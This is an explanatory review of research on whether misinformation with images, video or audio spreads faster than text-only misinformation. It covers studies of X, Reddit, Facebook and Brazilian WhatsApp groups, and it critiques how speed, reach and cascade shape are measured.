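# Multimodal misinformation: how fast it spreads compared with text, and the harm done by fake audio and video

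## What multimodal misinformation is, and how the speed of its spread is measured

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. Modality is the form a message takes: text, image, audio or video. Multimodal misinformation uses an image, audio or video, usually together with text. It ranges from an old photograph with a false caption to a synthetic video of a politician. Much of what people see online now mixes these forms. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, note that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube are wholly multimodal and that X (formerly Twitter), Facebook and Reddit are mostly multimodal.

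Researchers and fact-checkers often say that false claims in images, audio or video spread faster than false claims in text, and some conclude that fact-checkers should deal with them first. The claim is hard to test as stated because "faster" can refer to several quantities and the category covers material made in very different ways.

The definition leaves out intent because an outsider can usually establish whether a claim is false, but seldom whether the person who shared it believed it. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), a study of Twitter, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral likewise sorted stories by whether they were true and made no claim about anyone's motives. They also avoided the term "fake news" because politicians had turned it into a label for outlets that did not support them.

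### Miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated media

Miscaptioned media are genuine recordings or pictures presented with a false date, place or meaning. Borenstein and colleagues describe an X user who announced that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was now "BANNED on ALL Apple + Google devices" and attached a picture of a news report. According to the report, the two companies' app stores had blocked the app only in Italy and some other countries. The user did not need to alter the picture, because the false claim was in the text above it.

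Edited media are genuine recordings or pictures that someone has altered, for example by cutting or retouching. In May 2019, a slowed-down clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, circulated on Facebook. Someone had reduced it to about three-quarters of its original speed, which made her speech sound slurred. Slowing a clip this way takes only ordinary editing software.

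AI-generated media come from a generative model. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) reproduces an example from X, a picture of the pope with a rainbow flag. This picture is also a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Many AI-generated media are not deepfakes because they impersonate nobody. The paper includes one such picture, of a building, which an X user exposed as synthetic by comparing it with satellite images of the stated location. Some deepfakes are hard to classify because they are only partly AI-generated, such as a genuine video in which AI has changed only the speaker's lips and voice.

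A voice note is a short audio message that people record and forward in a messaging app. A misleading voice note may be an old recording passed off as new, a recording that someone has cut, or a fake made with a cloned voice. In the simplest case, a real person records themselves saying something untrue. None of the three categories covers that case, since the recording is genuine and nobody has misdescribed it.

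Schemes for classifying still images have similar gaps. Borenstein and colleagues report that earlier schemes left many cases unclassified, including about 40% of images under a 2024 scheme by Dufour and colleagues. One post they collected has a labeled diagram of a melting iceberg, offered as a "science lesson" for people at a global warming conference. The falsehood is an argument made through the drawing. To handle such cases, they built a finer taxonomy using image posts from X in seven languages. Its main axis is the mechanism, meaning how an image and a text together produce a false impression. Five further axes cover matters such as the type of image, the topic and the image's rhetorical role. They also report that pictures giving a slanted view of something true are among the most common types.

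### How common each kind is

The three-way division is coarse, but Chrysidis and colleagues have applied it to a very large dataset, CONVEX. They built it from Community Notes, X's system in which users write notes on misleading posts. X shows a note to the public only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The researchers began with 1,806,168 notes from January 2021 to January 2026 whose writers had marked the post as misleading. They kept the notes that contained words such as "photo" or "footage", fetched the posts, and dropped those that were no longer accessible. This left 66,135 note-post pairs about images and 86,131 about videos, with no category for audio.

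Software assigned labels in two ways. A keyword search of each note produced one label, with "photoshopped", for instance, indicating edited media. Gemma 3, a Google model that processes images and text, produced a second label from the post, the media and the note. When the two labels disagreed, the researchers ran Gemma 3 again with the keyword label in its prompt and used the majority of the three answers. They then checked 600 pairs by hand, 100 for each combination of category and medium.

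| Category | Share of image pairs | Agreement with hand check | Share of video pairs | Agreement with hand check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 92% | 75.6% | 91% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 95% | 9.3% | 88% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 91% | 12.8% | 87% |

Miscaptioned media is the largest category by too wide a margin for labeling errors to explain. The order of the two smaller video categories, edited and AI-generated, is less certain. If about 9% of the videos labeled miscaptioned belong elsewhere, they make up nearly 7% of all the videos, equal to most of the edited category. Depending on where they belong, relabeling them could easily reverse the order of the two smaller categories.

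The percentages also count only notes on posts that an X user criticized, including notes that X never showed to the public. The keyword filter skips posts whose notes do not mention the picture, so the data probably include few images that merely accompany a false text. The figures also combine five years in which the mix was changing. Chrysidis and colleagues identified 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025, so the overall 16.3% probably understates the recent share. Even with these limitations, a claim about how fast "multimodal misinformation" spreads on X is mainly a claim about real pictures and footage with false descriptions.

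### Four meanings of "spreads faster"

People often say that a post spread fast when they mean only that it spread widely. Reach is the number of people who see a post, or the number of views it gets. Engagement is the number of reactions to it, such as likes, replies and reposts. Neither measures speed, because a video with a million views may have taken a day or a year to get them.

In CONVEX, Chrysidis and colleagues count a post as viral if its total of reposts, likes and replies is in the top 1% for that month. Their finding that AI-generated posts are over-represented among viral posts is therefore about engagement.

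Measuring speed in the strict sense requires timestamps, which researchers use in at least three ways. They can record how long a post takes to reach a given number of shares, such as 1,000. They can measure the inter-share time, which is the time between one share of an item and the next. Or they can calculate the half-life, which is the time a post takes to get half of all the reposts or views it will ever get.

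These measures can give opposite results. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports that, in one large set of Twitter rumors, cascades of false rumors lasted an average of 149.61 hours and cascades of true ones 71.62 hours. A false rumor that is shared for six days will tend to have a long half-life, which makes it slow by that measure, but it may still reach its thousandth share well before a true rumor that stops spreading after three days.

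The fourth meaning is the shape of the cascade, which is the tree formed by a post and all the reposts that descend from it. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of reposts, and its maximum breadth is the largest number of reposts at any one level. If 10,000 followers repost a celebrity's photograph directly, the tree is broad and shallow. A rumor that passes from friend to friend makes a deep tree, which is what people usually have in mind when they say that something "went viral."

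Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, devised a single number to separate the two. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of people in a cascade, where distance means the number of repost links on the path between them. For a cascade T of n people, with d(i, j) as the distance between persons i and j:

ν(T) = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j)

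A post shared among five people can spread as a broadcast, in which one person posts and the other four repost directly from that person, or as a chain, in which each person reposts from the one before. Either way, there are ten pairs of people.

| Distance between the pair | Pairs in the broadcast | Pairs in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of distances | 16 | 20 |
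| Structural virality | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The gap between the two scores is small for five people and grows quickly as the number of people increases. With 1,000 people, the broadcast scores just under 2, the upper limit for any pure broadcast, and the chain scores about 334.

Structural virality does not measure how fast something spreads. Goel and colleagues drew a sample of cascades with between 100 and 1,000 participants, ranging from almost pure broadcasts to long branching trees. Some ended in less than an hour and others lasted three days, with no consistent relationship between duration and shape. Videos could therefore spread "more virally" than text in this sense without spreading faster.

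Shape is also the least reliable of the four quantities, because researchers mostly have to guess it. Twitter and similar platforms credit every repost to the original poster, even when the reposter saw the message through somebody else. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, tested how much the guess matters. They took more than 40,000 cascades from the study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, which had reconstructed them by assuming that people repost only from accounts they follow. They rebuilt the 28,062 cascades that had at least three participants, using nine other sets of assumptions that varied the weight given to accounts with many followers and to accounts that had reposted recently.

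For cascades of about 100 people or more, fewer than 20% of all the links in the old and new trees combined appeared in both. Depth, breadth and structural virality also changed, and 122 of 135 comparisons between methods showed a statistically significant difference. Goel and colleagues were more confident about their own trees. They reported that they could identify the true source of a repost in about 95% of instances, partly because users in 2011 and 2012 often credited the person they were copying.

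The number and timing of reposts do not depend on this guesswork, so the time a post took to reach 1,500 people is a more reliable measure than the time it took to reach a depth of ten.

### Why a bigger cascade looks faster

The time to a given number of shares is a firm measure, but it depends on how many shares a post eventually gets. Suppose two posts each get half of their eventual shares in the first ten hours, half of what remains in the next ten, and so on. Post A ends up with 2,000 shares and post B with 20,000. If S is the final number of shares, the number after t hours is S × (1 − 2^(−t/10)).

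Post A reaches 1,000 shares, half of its total, after ten hours. Post B reaches 1,000 in about 44 minutes, because that is only 5% of its total. Measured by time to 1,000 shares, B is more than 13 times as fast. But both have a half-life of ten hours, and they would follow the same curve on a graph of percentage of final total against time. Inter-share time has the same weakness as time to 1,000. B collects shares at ten times A's rate throughout, so its gaps are on average a tenth as long. A comparison by time to 1,000 shares would also leave out a post that stopped at 900.

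More people shared post B in the first hour, but only because B was the more popular post, so reporting that B is both bigger and faster counts the same fact twice.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral studied about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, involving about three million people. Six fact-checking organizations had rated the stories, and the researchers found the cascades through replies that linked to the fact-checks. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten. False stories also spread further, deeper and more broadly. The result held when the researchers removed automated accounts, and in a separate sample of stories that three students rated and no fact-checking organization had covered.

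But the cascades differed greatly in size. Science News Explores reported in *On Twitter, fake news has greater allure than truth does* that true stories reached at most about 1,600 people, while the largest false cascade reached almost 47,000. As with posts A and B, the figure for true news at 1,500 people can therefore only come from a few cascades that had nearly finished growing, while many of the false cascades that passed that mark were still near their beginning.

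In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalyzed the data. According to Orozco Camacho's seminar slides on the paper, the researchers paired each true cascade with a randomly chosen false cascade of the same size and left out every cascade without a match. They then compared the two groups again on depth, breadth, structural virality and speed.

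False cascades were still larger overall, but Juul reports in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* that false and true cascades of the same size show no significant difference. The remaining difference was in infectiousness, the chance that a person who sees a story passes it on. In Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Juul says that "fake news spreads person to person at a higher rate". That fits an earlier estimate by Vosoughi and colleagues that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, after allowing for the original poster's followers, activity and account age.

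In the simplest epidemic models, people catch an infection, pass it on for a while and recover. Raising the infectiousness makes large outbreaks more common but doesn't change what an outbreak of a given size looks like. An outbreak of four people always consists of three new infections and four recoveries, and the order of those events decides the shape of the tree. Juul and Ugander simulated cascades on an idealized network in which everybody has contact with everybody. Matching cascades on size removed the differences in shape between sets that came from the same model with different infectiousness, but not between sets that came from different models. Matching on size is therefore a rough test of whether two kinds of content spread by the same process, and by that test true and false news spread by the same process.

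The depths and breadths in this comparison come from the reconstructed trees that DeVerna and colleagues questioned, although the sizes do not. Matching on size also addresses a narrower question than the one most people ask. If falsehood makes a story more infectious, and infectiousness makes it large, then holding size constant removes much of the effect of falsehood. The matched comparison is right for finding out whether false stories take a different route through the network, but a fact-checker who wants to know how many people will have seen a false story by this evening needs the unmatched figures, which include differences in size.

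### Videos, pictures, news and petitions

Juul and Ugander ran the same test on a second dataset, which does distinguish between kinds of content, and in that dataset the differences remained. Goel and colleagues had collected the data by following about a billion Twitter posts between July 2011 and June 2012. Each post linked to a popular website for videos, pictures, news or petitions, such as YouTube, Instagram, the *New York Times* or Change.org.

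Very few postings spread. Every ten led to three reposts on average, so Goel and colleagues concentrated on the 219,855 cascades with at least 100 participants, about one in 4,000.

Pictures and videos spread mainly by broadcast. Even in cascades of 10,000 reposts or more, their median structural virality stayed below 3, close to the value for a single account whose followers all repost directly. Their structural virality had essentially no correlation with cascade size. Petitions had a median between 7 and 8, which corresponds to a branching tree three to four generations deep. The median for news rose from about 3 for cascades of 100 reposts to just under 8 for the largest.

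Goel and colleagues suspected that large accounts explained the difference, because celebrities with tens of millions of followers like to post pictures and videos, while few such accounts post petitions. If so, the difference depends as much on who posts each kind of content as on the content itself. In these data, petitions spread from friend to friend far more than videos did, contrary to the common picture of how a video "goes viral".

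The differences remained after matching, so petitions spread in deeper cascades than pictures did, even when the cascades were the same size. Under the epidemic models, this implies that the four kinds of content differed in more than how infectious they were. The finding concerns the shape of the spread and does not establish that any of the four reached people sooner. The data also come from a much earlier version of Twitter, before the platform made an algorithmic feed the default in 2016.

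### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Neither study tested whether false videos spread faster than false text. Vosoughi and colleagues compared false stories with true ones. The tweets in their data could contain text, photographs or links to articles, and the researchers used software to read the words inside images, but they did not compare modalities. Goel and colleagues compared four kinds of content but did not assess whether any of it was true. They also had no text-only category, because every item was a link, and news articles may well include photographs.

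The claim that false posts spread faster than true ones is separate from the claim that video spreads faster than text, and either could hold without the other. Suppose that true posts get ten shares on average and false posts get 17, whether they contain a video or only words. False posts then get 70% more shares, but video makes no difference. It is also possible that videos are shared more than text, whether they are true or false. Vosoughi and colleagues compared false posts with true ones, so their result is not evidence that deepfakes spread faster than text.

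Every post in CONVEX has an image or a video, so the dataset can be used to compare AI-generated media with miscaptioned media, but not to compare either with text posts. A direct test has to compare false posts with and without images, audio or video. It also has to adjust for how many followers the posting accounts have, since almost any format will seem to spread fast when an account with ten million followers posts it.

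## Whether posts with images or video spread faster on public platforms

*Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2023), a survey of software for checking claims, states in its abstract that multimodal misinformation "spreads faster than its text-only counterparts". The introduction gives three reasons for checking such material: it spreads faster, people find it more credible, and generative models have made it easier to produce. But the introduction's sentence about speed is about multimodal content in general, which "spreads faster and has a higher engagement than text-only posts", and the only source cited for it is a marketing study about airlines and cars.

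### The study behind the claim

Li and Xie (2020), in *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, asked whether pictures make people engage more with posts about products. According to a column by marketing professor Marko Sarstedt on the website of BVMC, a German association of marketing clubs, the study covered more than 34,000 tweets about airlines and SUV makers, plus about 2,000 Instagram posts. Only the tweets allow a comparison with text-only posts, because every Instagram post has a picture or video.

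*Using Images to Increase Social Media Engagement* (2021), Li and Xie's summary of their main results for real estate agents, reports that adding an image raised retweets by an average of 119% for tweets about air travel and 213% for tweets about SUVs. Likes rose by 87% and 151%, respectively. The researchers adjusted for people choosing which tweets to illustrate. Otherwise, if an airline saved its photographs for its best offers, photographs would look more effective than they are.

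These large effects support what Akhtar and colleagues say about engagement. They are much weaker evidence about speed, since one tweet can get three times as many retweets as another and have the same half-life. The analysis also did not distinguish true tweets from false ones.

Some of the detailed findings also make it risky to apply the averages to misinformation. Professional, well-composed photographs did best and screenshots did worst, but misleading images are often screenshots. Borenstein and colleagues found that screenshots of news reports are especially common in misinformation about vaccination on X. Pictures of human faces raised engagement by 38% to 291% on Twitter but had no such effect on Instagram, where faces are more common. Tweets that only linked to a picture got less engagement than tweets with no picture, so the advantage of images seems to depend on how the platform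 displays them.

Akhtar and colleagues treat a count as a speed, and so does *Multimodal Misinformation Detection Using Early Fusion of Linguistic, Visual, and Social Features* (2025), which uses retweets and likes to measure how misinformation spreads on Twitter. Misleading tweets from verified accounts got more than twice as many retweets as others and almost three times as many likes. The paper describes this as helping them to "spread faster", but the counts don't show how quickly the tweets spread.

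### Misleading posts on X, with and without media

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) comes closest to a direct test because its data include misleading posts without images or video. The data cover 82,076 posts that appeared on X between January 2023 and January 2025, each with at least one Community Note that raters had found helpful. The paper's percentages imply that about 36,000 of the posts had images, 22,000 had videos and 24,000 had no media.

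The posts got 1,404 reposts on average, with a standard deviation of 3,215, so a small number of very popular posts account for much of the total. The researchers therefore used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary this much. It treats the logarithm of the expected count as a sum of terms:

log(expected reposts) = constant + AI-generated + sentiment + believability + harmfulness + topic + media type + followers + accounts followed + account age + verified status + month

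The model by Drolsbach and colleagues predicts 45.86% more reposts for a post with a video than for a post that has no media but is otherwise the same. For a post with an image, it predicts 30.03% more. If the model predicts 1,000 reposts for a text post, it predicts about 1,300 for the same post with an image and about 1,460 with a video. These percentages come from coefficients of 0.377 for video and 0.263 for images. The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so adding a video multiplies the predicted number of reposts by e^0.377, or about 1.458. The published video figure is slightly higher, presumably because it was calculated from the unrounded coefficient.

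The picture changes with the outcome. The paper's appendix has coefficients for reposts, likes and impressions (the number of times X displayed the post) from a version of the model that also accounts for whether note writers had marked the media as manipulated. Converted into percentages, they are:

| Compared with posts without media | Reposts | Likes | Impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with images | +31% | +43% | −7% |
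| Posts with videos | +46% | +23% | +27% |

Posts with images got more reposts than text posts, despite slightly fewer views. Dividing the repost factor by the view factor gives roughly 41% more reposts per impression for images and 15% more for videos. Video did better than text in this table when spread is measured by reach, and images did slightly worse.

Drolsbach and colleagues do not explain the result for images. X's ranking of posts could be part of the reason. In the same model, the gap between impressions and reposts was even wider for verified accounts, which got about 89% more impressions and 41% fewer reposts than other accounts. The researchers suggest that X's algorithm may give those accounts extra visibility.

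### How far the X result can be trusted

Drolsbach and colleagues wanted to know whether AI-generated misinformation differs from other misinformation, and they chose media type and their other variables to make that comparison fair. Someone measuring the effect of video would choose different variables. For example, the researchers included believability, which Gemma 3 rated from each post's text and media together, so adding a picture to a post can change its rating. Posts with medium believability got fewer reposts than posts with low believability. If a picture makes a false claim look more plausible, the resulting change in reposts is included in the estimate for believability, not the one for images.

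The model also adjusts for an account's size but not its type. An account that specializes in breaking news footage may have followers who repost nearly everything. Its posts would then raise the figure for video even if the same followers would have reposted a written report just as readily.

The baseline has a problem too, because its 24,000 posts with "no media" include some that link to media. One of the paper's examples is a deepfake that the user shared through a link. Li and Xie found that linked pictures did worse than plain text. If the same was true here, the links lowered the baseline and made attached images and videos look better than they would against text alone.

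Including only posts with helpful notes could bias the result in either direction. If raters quickly agree that a picture is fake but take longer to agree that a written claim is misleading, unpopular picture posts would enter the data easily, while text posts would enter mainly when they were popular enough to attract many raters. This would make pictures' advantage in spread look smaller than it is. If raters found text easier to judge, the bias would be reversed.

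*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that engagement fell more after a note appeared on posts with images or videos than on text-only posts. Every post that Drolsbach and colleagues studied had such a note, so the gap between media and text was probably somewhat wider before the notes appeared. The difference is unlikely to be large, because Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes removed only 11.6% of a post's lifetime reposts on average.

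Despite these problems, it is reasonable to believe that misleading posts with images or videos get more reposts on X than misleading posts without them. The sample is large, the effect is sizable, and Li and Xie found an effect in the same direction in a quite different set of tweets. The exact percentages are less certain. The data also give only total reposts, not when they happened, so they don't show how fast the posts spread.

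### AI-generated posts compared with other misinformation

Drolsbach and colleagues set out to study the 6,024 posts, 7.33% of the total, whose notes referred to AI-generated content. With the other variables held constant, these posts got 15.91% more reposts, 19.25% more likes and 12.28% more impressions than other misleading posts. The difference in reposts is about half the difference between posts with images and posts without media.

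The study found that AI-generated misinformation gets more engagement than other misinformation of the same media type. This is not a comparison with text, because most of the other misleading posts also had images or videos, and about one in eight of the AI-generated posts had no attached media.

People's taste for entertainment may explain some of this. Entertainment was the topic of 18.73% of the AI-generated posts and 9.89% of the others. Gemma 3 rated 76.83% of the AI-generated posts as having low believability, against 61.50% of the others. The analysis adjusts for topic and believability, but only in broad categories, and a funny fake picture of a celebrity may be more shareable than other posts labelled "entertainment". People can also repost such a picture without believing it.

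Chrysidis and colleagues made a similar comparison in CONVEX, where a viral post is one in the top 1% for engagement that month. For each category of misinformation c and month m, they calculated a "virality share":

V(c, m) = P(c | viral, m) / P(c | m)

The top of the fraction is the category's share of viral posts, and the bottom is its share of all posts. A value of 1 means that the category is as common among viral posts as it is elsewhere. The averages over the months were:

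| Category | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

If AI-generated pictures make up 16% of image posts in a month, a virality share of 1.56 means they make up 25% of the viral ones. In other words, about 1.56% of AI-generated pictures reach the top 1%, compared with 0.91% of miscaptioned ones.

Miscaptioned media are still the largest group of viral posts because there are so many of them. Multiplying each category's share of CONVEX by the share of its posts that went viral suggests that miscaptioned media make up more than half of the viral images and nearly three-quarters of the viral videos.

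The values for single months are unreliable because the top 1% of image posts in an average month is perhaps 20 posts, so a few popular fakes could change the figure substantially. But AI-generated media was over-represented in most months studied, so chance is unlikely to explain the average.

Chrysidis and colleagues set the 1% virality threshold separately for images and videos, so 1% of each go viral by definition. That share therefore cannot show whether videos are more likely to go viral than images, and it also lacks a comparison with text.

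Likes also dominate the engagement totals. In the data of Drolsbach and colleagues, the average misleading post had about seven likes for every repost, and a post can therefore go viral by this definition without many people passing it on. Chrysidis and colleagues examined this with a second measure, the engagement index. They took logarithms of reposts, replies and likes and expressed each as a number of standard deviations above or below that month's average, written z:

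E = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2 × z(likes)

A post with average reposts and replies, but likes one standard deviation above average, scores −2. AI-generated posts scored lower than miscaptioned ones for both images and videos, meaning they drew fewer replies and reposts for a given number of likes. The unadjusted figures from Drolsbach and colleagues show the same pattern, with AI-generated posts getting 47.82% more likes than other misleading posts but only 16.90% more reposts. AI-generated media therefore have a smaller advantage in passing false claims from person to person than the virality share suggests.

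### Images on Reddit

Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, did measure time. They gathered 5,660 posts from five communities on Reddit, including r/politics, r/conspiracy and r/deepfakes, and grouped posts that shared the same image into 1,804 cascades. One classifier labeled post titles as misinformation or not, and another labeled images as AI-generated or not. The averages for each combination of labels were:

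| Labels | Posts in the cascade | Hours to first repost | Hours to peak resharing | Lifespan in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.3 | 126 | 3,533 | 1,182 |
| AI-generated only | 5.1 | 352 | 944 | 2,023 |
| Misinformation only | 2.6 | 2,370 | 2,473 | 2,198 |
| Both | 27.0 | 1,388 | 174 | 13,848 |

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that misinformation with AI-generated images "spreads faster and further". The evidence for "faster" is the 174 hours to peak resharing. But images with neither label were the fastest to get a first repost, at about five days, compared with 58 days for images with both labels and 99 days for those labeled only as misinformation.

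The reported times are also hard to reconcile. According to the averages, cascades with both labels peaked 1,214 hours before their first repost, and cascades with neither label peaked long after they had ended. The averages must come from different sets of cascades or use different starting points, but the paper does not specify which.

Another doubt is that labeling errors may partly explain the size of the cascades with both labels. The title classifier agreed with a human reader on 79.5% of 100 titles. If it wrongly labels one accurate title in ten as misinformation, a cascade of two accurate posts has a 19% chance of getting at least one false label, and a cascade of 27 has a 94% chance. If one labeled post was enough to label the whole cascade, large cascades would end up in the misinformation groups because they were large. The same problem affects the paper's statistical model, in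 which the number of labeled posts in a cascade was among the strongest predictors of how far it spread, because larger cascades can contain more labeled posts.

The cascade depths add little information beyond the number of posts. Reddit does not record where a user found an image, so the researchers linked each post to the one before it in time, unless Reddit had recorded a crosspost. This turns nearly every cascade into a chain, and in all four groups the average depth is exactly one less than the average number of posts.

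The figures for individual posts avoid the grouping problem, and they contradict the results from X. Among posts with misleading titles, those with AI-generated images had an average score (Reddit's count of upvotes) of 22,991, and those with other images averaged 35,567. The variation within each group was larger than either average, so this is weak evidence that AI-generated images did worse. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an advantage on X will hold on other platforms. Like CONVEX, the study had no text-only group, so it cannot compare posts with images to posts with only text.

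### Misleading and accurate images on Facebook

False images do not necessarily get more shares than accurate ones, even if images get more shares than text. Yang, Davis and Hindman examined this in *Visual Misinformation on Facebook*, using 13,284,364 image posts from public pages and groups in the three months before the 2020 US election. They checked a random sample of 1,000 image posts about US politics by hand, looking at the accompanying text as well as the picture, and found misinformation in 226 (23%). The main types were doctored images, memes with misleading words, genuine images in misleading posts, and screenshots of misleading text.

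The researchers then compared engagement, defined as the sum of likes, shares, comments and other reactions. Smaller groups, whose posts have smaller audiences, were more likely to post misinformation, so the researchers adjusted for the number of members. After this adjustment, misleading posts had 28.9 fewer reactions than the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers write in Texas A&M University's *Visual Misinformation Is Widespread On Facebook* that misinformation "didn't guarantee virality" but did not make it less likely either.

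This differs from what Vosoughi and colleagues found on Twitter, where false stories were more likely to be retweeted than true ones. The two results are compatible because the studies covered different platforms, years and material. Vosoughi and colleagues studied fact-checked stories, which are an unusual selection, while Yang and colleagues drew their posts at random from political pages and groups. But a sample of 1,000 is small when engagement is so uneven that a few very popular posts can determine the average. The study by Yang and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference.

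The study also has no text posts. It found that misleading images made up a quarter of political images on Facebook and were about as popular as the rest. Fact-checkers could reasonably care more about how common these images were than about their popularity, since a quarter is a lot of material even if it has no particular tendency to spread.

### Studies that measure time

A few studies measure how quickly posts spread on public platforms, but they do not compare false posts in different modalities. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023) found that the median tweet got half of its views within 79.5 minutes. The paper mentions attached images only as a possible topic for future research.

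*Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) measured how long news videos took to get half the views they received in their first 24 hours. A quarter of the videos reached that point within four hours, and country averages ranged from 4 to 15 hours. The much shorter figure for tweets doesn't show that text spreads faster than video, because people find YouTube videos through search and recommendations long after publication, while a tweet soon drops down the feed. The difference between the platforms could easily be larger than any difference between modalities.

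Matatov, Naaman and Amir (2022), in *Stop the [Image] Steal*, tracked the 40 most popular images on Twitter that promoted the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 US election. Most reached a significant part of their total spread within several hours. That is fast by the standards of fact-checking but no faster than the typical tweet, and the researchers chose the images because they were popular. Many of the images were also pictures of text. Researchers who compare image posts with text posts have to decide how to classify a screenshot of a paragraph, which is posted as an image but contains only writing.

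No study seems to have measured how long misinformation takes to spread on a public platform with and without images or video. TikTok and YouTube have too few text-only posts for a good comparison. X is better suited, and much of the necessary data already exists. Slaughter and colleagues recorded reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes for 40,078 posts that had at least a proposed note, some with media and some without. They also recovered the full public repost history of 36,408 of them from the moment of posting. They used these records to estimate the effect of notes, but a researcher could also use them to match posts by account size and compare how long those with and without media took to reach 1,000 reposts.

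## Whether images and voice notes spread faster in messaging apps

Studies of WhatsApp have measured the inter-share time, or gap between shares, which studies of public platforms mostly leave out. The most detailed ones use messages from Brazil in 2018, when political groups were active during a truck drivers' strike in May and a presidential election in October. Much of this work comes from one group of researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais who used the same or overlapping data, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

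### How messages travel on WhatsApp

WhatsApp messages spread only when people send or forward them to other people or groups, whereas X's algorithm can also put posts in strangers' feeds. In 2018, a WhatsApp group could hold 256 people. Users could forward a message to 20 chats at once, or to five in India, where news reports had linked rumors on the app to mob killings. By the end of 2019, the forwarding limit was five chats everywhere.

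WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, and it publishes no counts of views or forwards. Researchers therefore rely on public groups, whose administrators have posted invitation links online. They join these groups with a few phones and save everything that members post. In these studies, a "share" is one appearance of an item in a monitored group.

This method leaves out private chats among family, friends and colleagues, where most conversation takes place, so it makes spread look slower than it is. Suppose a recording appears in a monitored group at noon, passes through ten family chats and reaches another monitored group at six. The researchers see one six-hour gap instead of eleven short ones. If people share voice notes privately more than texts, voice notes will look slow in the public groups even if they are not.

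### What people sent in Brazilian political groups

Resende, Melo and colleagues (2019), in *(Mis)Information Dissemination in WhatsApp*, monitored 141 political groups during the strike and 364 during the campaign for the first round of the election. Members sent:

| Type of message | Strike | Share | Election campaign | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 95,424 | 78% | 591,162 | 75% |
| Images | 11,610 | 10% | 110,954 | 14% |
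| Videos | 9,752 | 8% | 73,310 | 9% |
| Audio | 4,995 | 4% | 14,488 | 2% |

These counts don't show which format spreads best, because much of the text was presumably conversation that nobody meant to forward. To measure spread, researchers have to recognize the same item each time it appears. Resende and colleagues did this for images with software that gives each one a fingerprint based on how it looks, so near-identical copies match. Most images appeared only once.

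### Misleading images compared with other images

To find misleading images, the researchers sent 61 of the most-shared pictures from the campaign to Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency. Lupa judged that 47 made factual claims. Fact-checkers had already examined 22 of those, rating 17 as misinformation and five as true. The researchers also ran images through Google's image search and looked for matches on fact-checking sites, which produced 70 misleading images. Only two images were on both lists, so the final set had 85. The most popular was a photograph of Fidel Castro edited to show Dilma Rousseff, a former president of Brazil, beside him. She was 11 when the original was taken.

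The 85 images matched to a fact-check were shared 1,168 times, or 13.7 times each, compared with 1.6 times each for the 69,590 unmatched images. About 60% of their re-shares came within 100 minutes of the previous share, compared with 40% for the unmatched images. Resende and colleagues took this as a sign of faster propagation. The time between an image's first and last share did not differ between the groups, and was no more than 100 hours for about 70% of the images in each.

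This compares false images with unchecked ones, some of which were probably false too. The false group is also skewed toward popular images, because fact-checkers tend to examine what is already circulating widely. All 85 misleading images had at least two shares, compared with only 22% of the others.

The shorter gaps between shares may only reflect the difference in popularity. An image that collects more shares over the same lifetime must have shorter gaps between them on average, as with the two hypothetical posts in the first section.

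About 35% of the misleading images appeared in the monitored groups before Google found them on the web, compared with 3% of the unchecked images. This suggests that many misleading images began in places where fact-checkers could not easily see them. It doesn't mean that a third of them went on to spread publicly, because some of the web pages were fact-checks of those same images.

### Misleading images compared with misleading texts

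The same research group also studied written messages from the election campaign, in *Analyzing Textual Misinformation Shared in WhatsApp Groups*. They took texts of at least 180 characters, used software to compare them with 1,234 claims that fact-checkers had rated false, and read the close matches. This yielded 69 distinct misleading texts. Putting the two sets side by side gives a comparison that is missing from the studies of public platforms:

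| Misleading items | Number | Total shares | Shares per item | Reached more than 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 85 | 1,168 | 13.7 | About 30% |
| Texts | 69 | 578 | 8.4 | About 20% |

On average, misleading images got about 64% more shares than misleading texts. Part of the gap probably comes from the method. Lupa's list consisted of the most-shared images, and there was no similar list for texts. Copies of an image are also easier to match than copies of a text, which people shorten or add to as they pass it on.

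Misleading texts also had longer gaps between shares than other texts. About 10% of their re-shares came within three minutes, compared with 20% for other texts. They lasted longer too, with about half still circulating ten days or more after they first appeared, while most other texts were gone within a day. In these groups, only misleading images spread more quickly than other messages. Some later summaries wrongly say that misleading texts did too.

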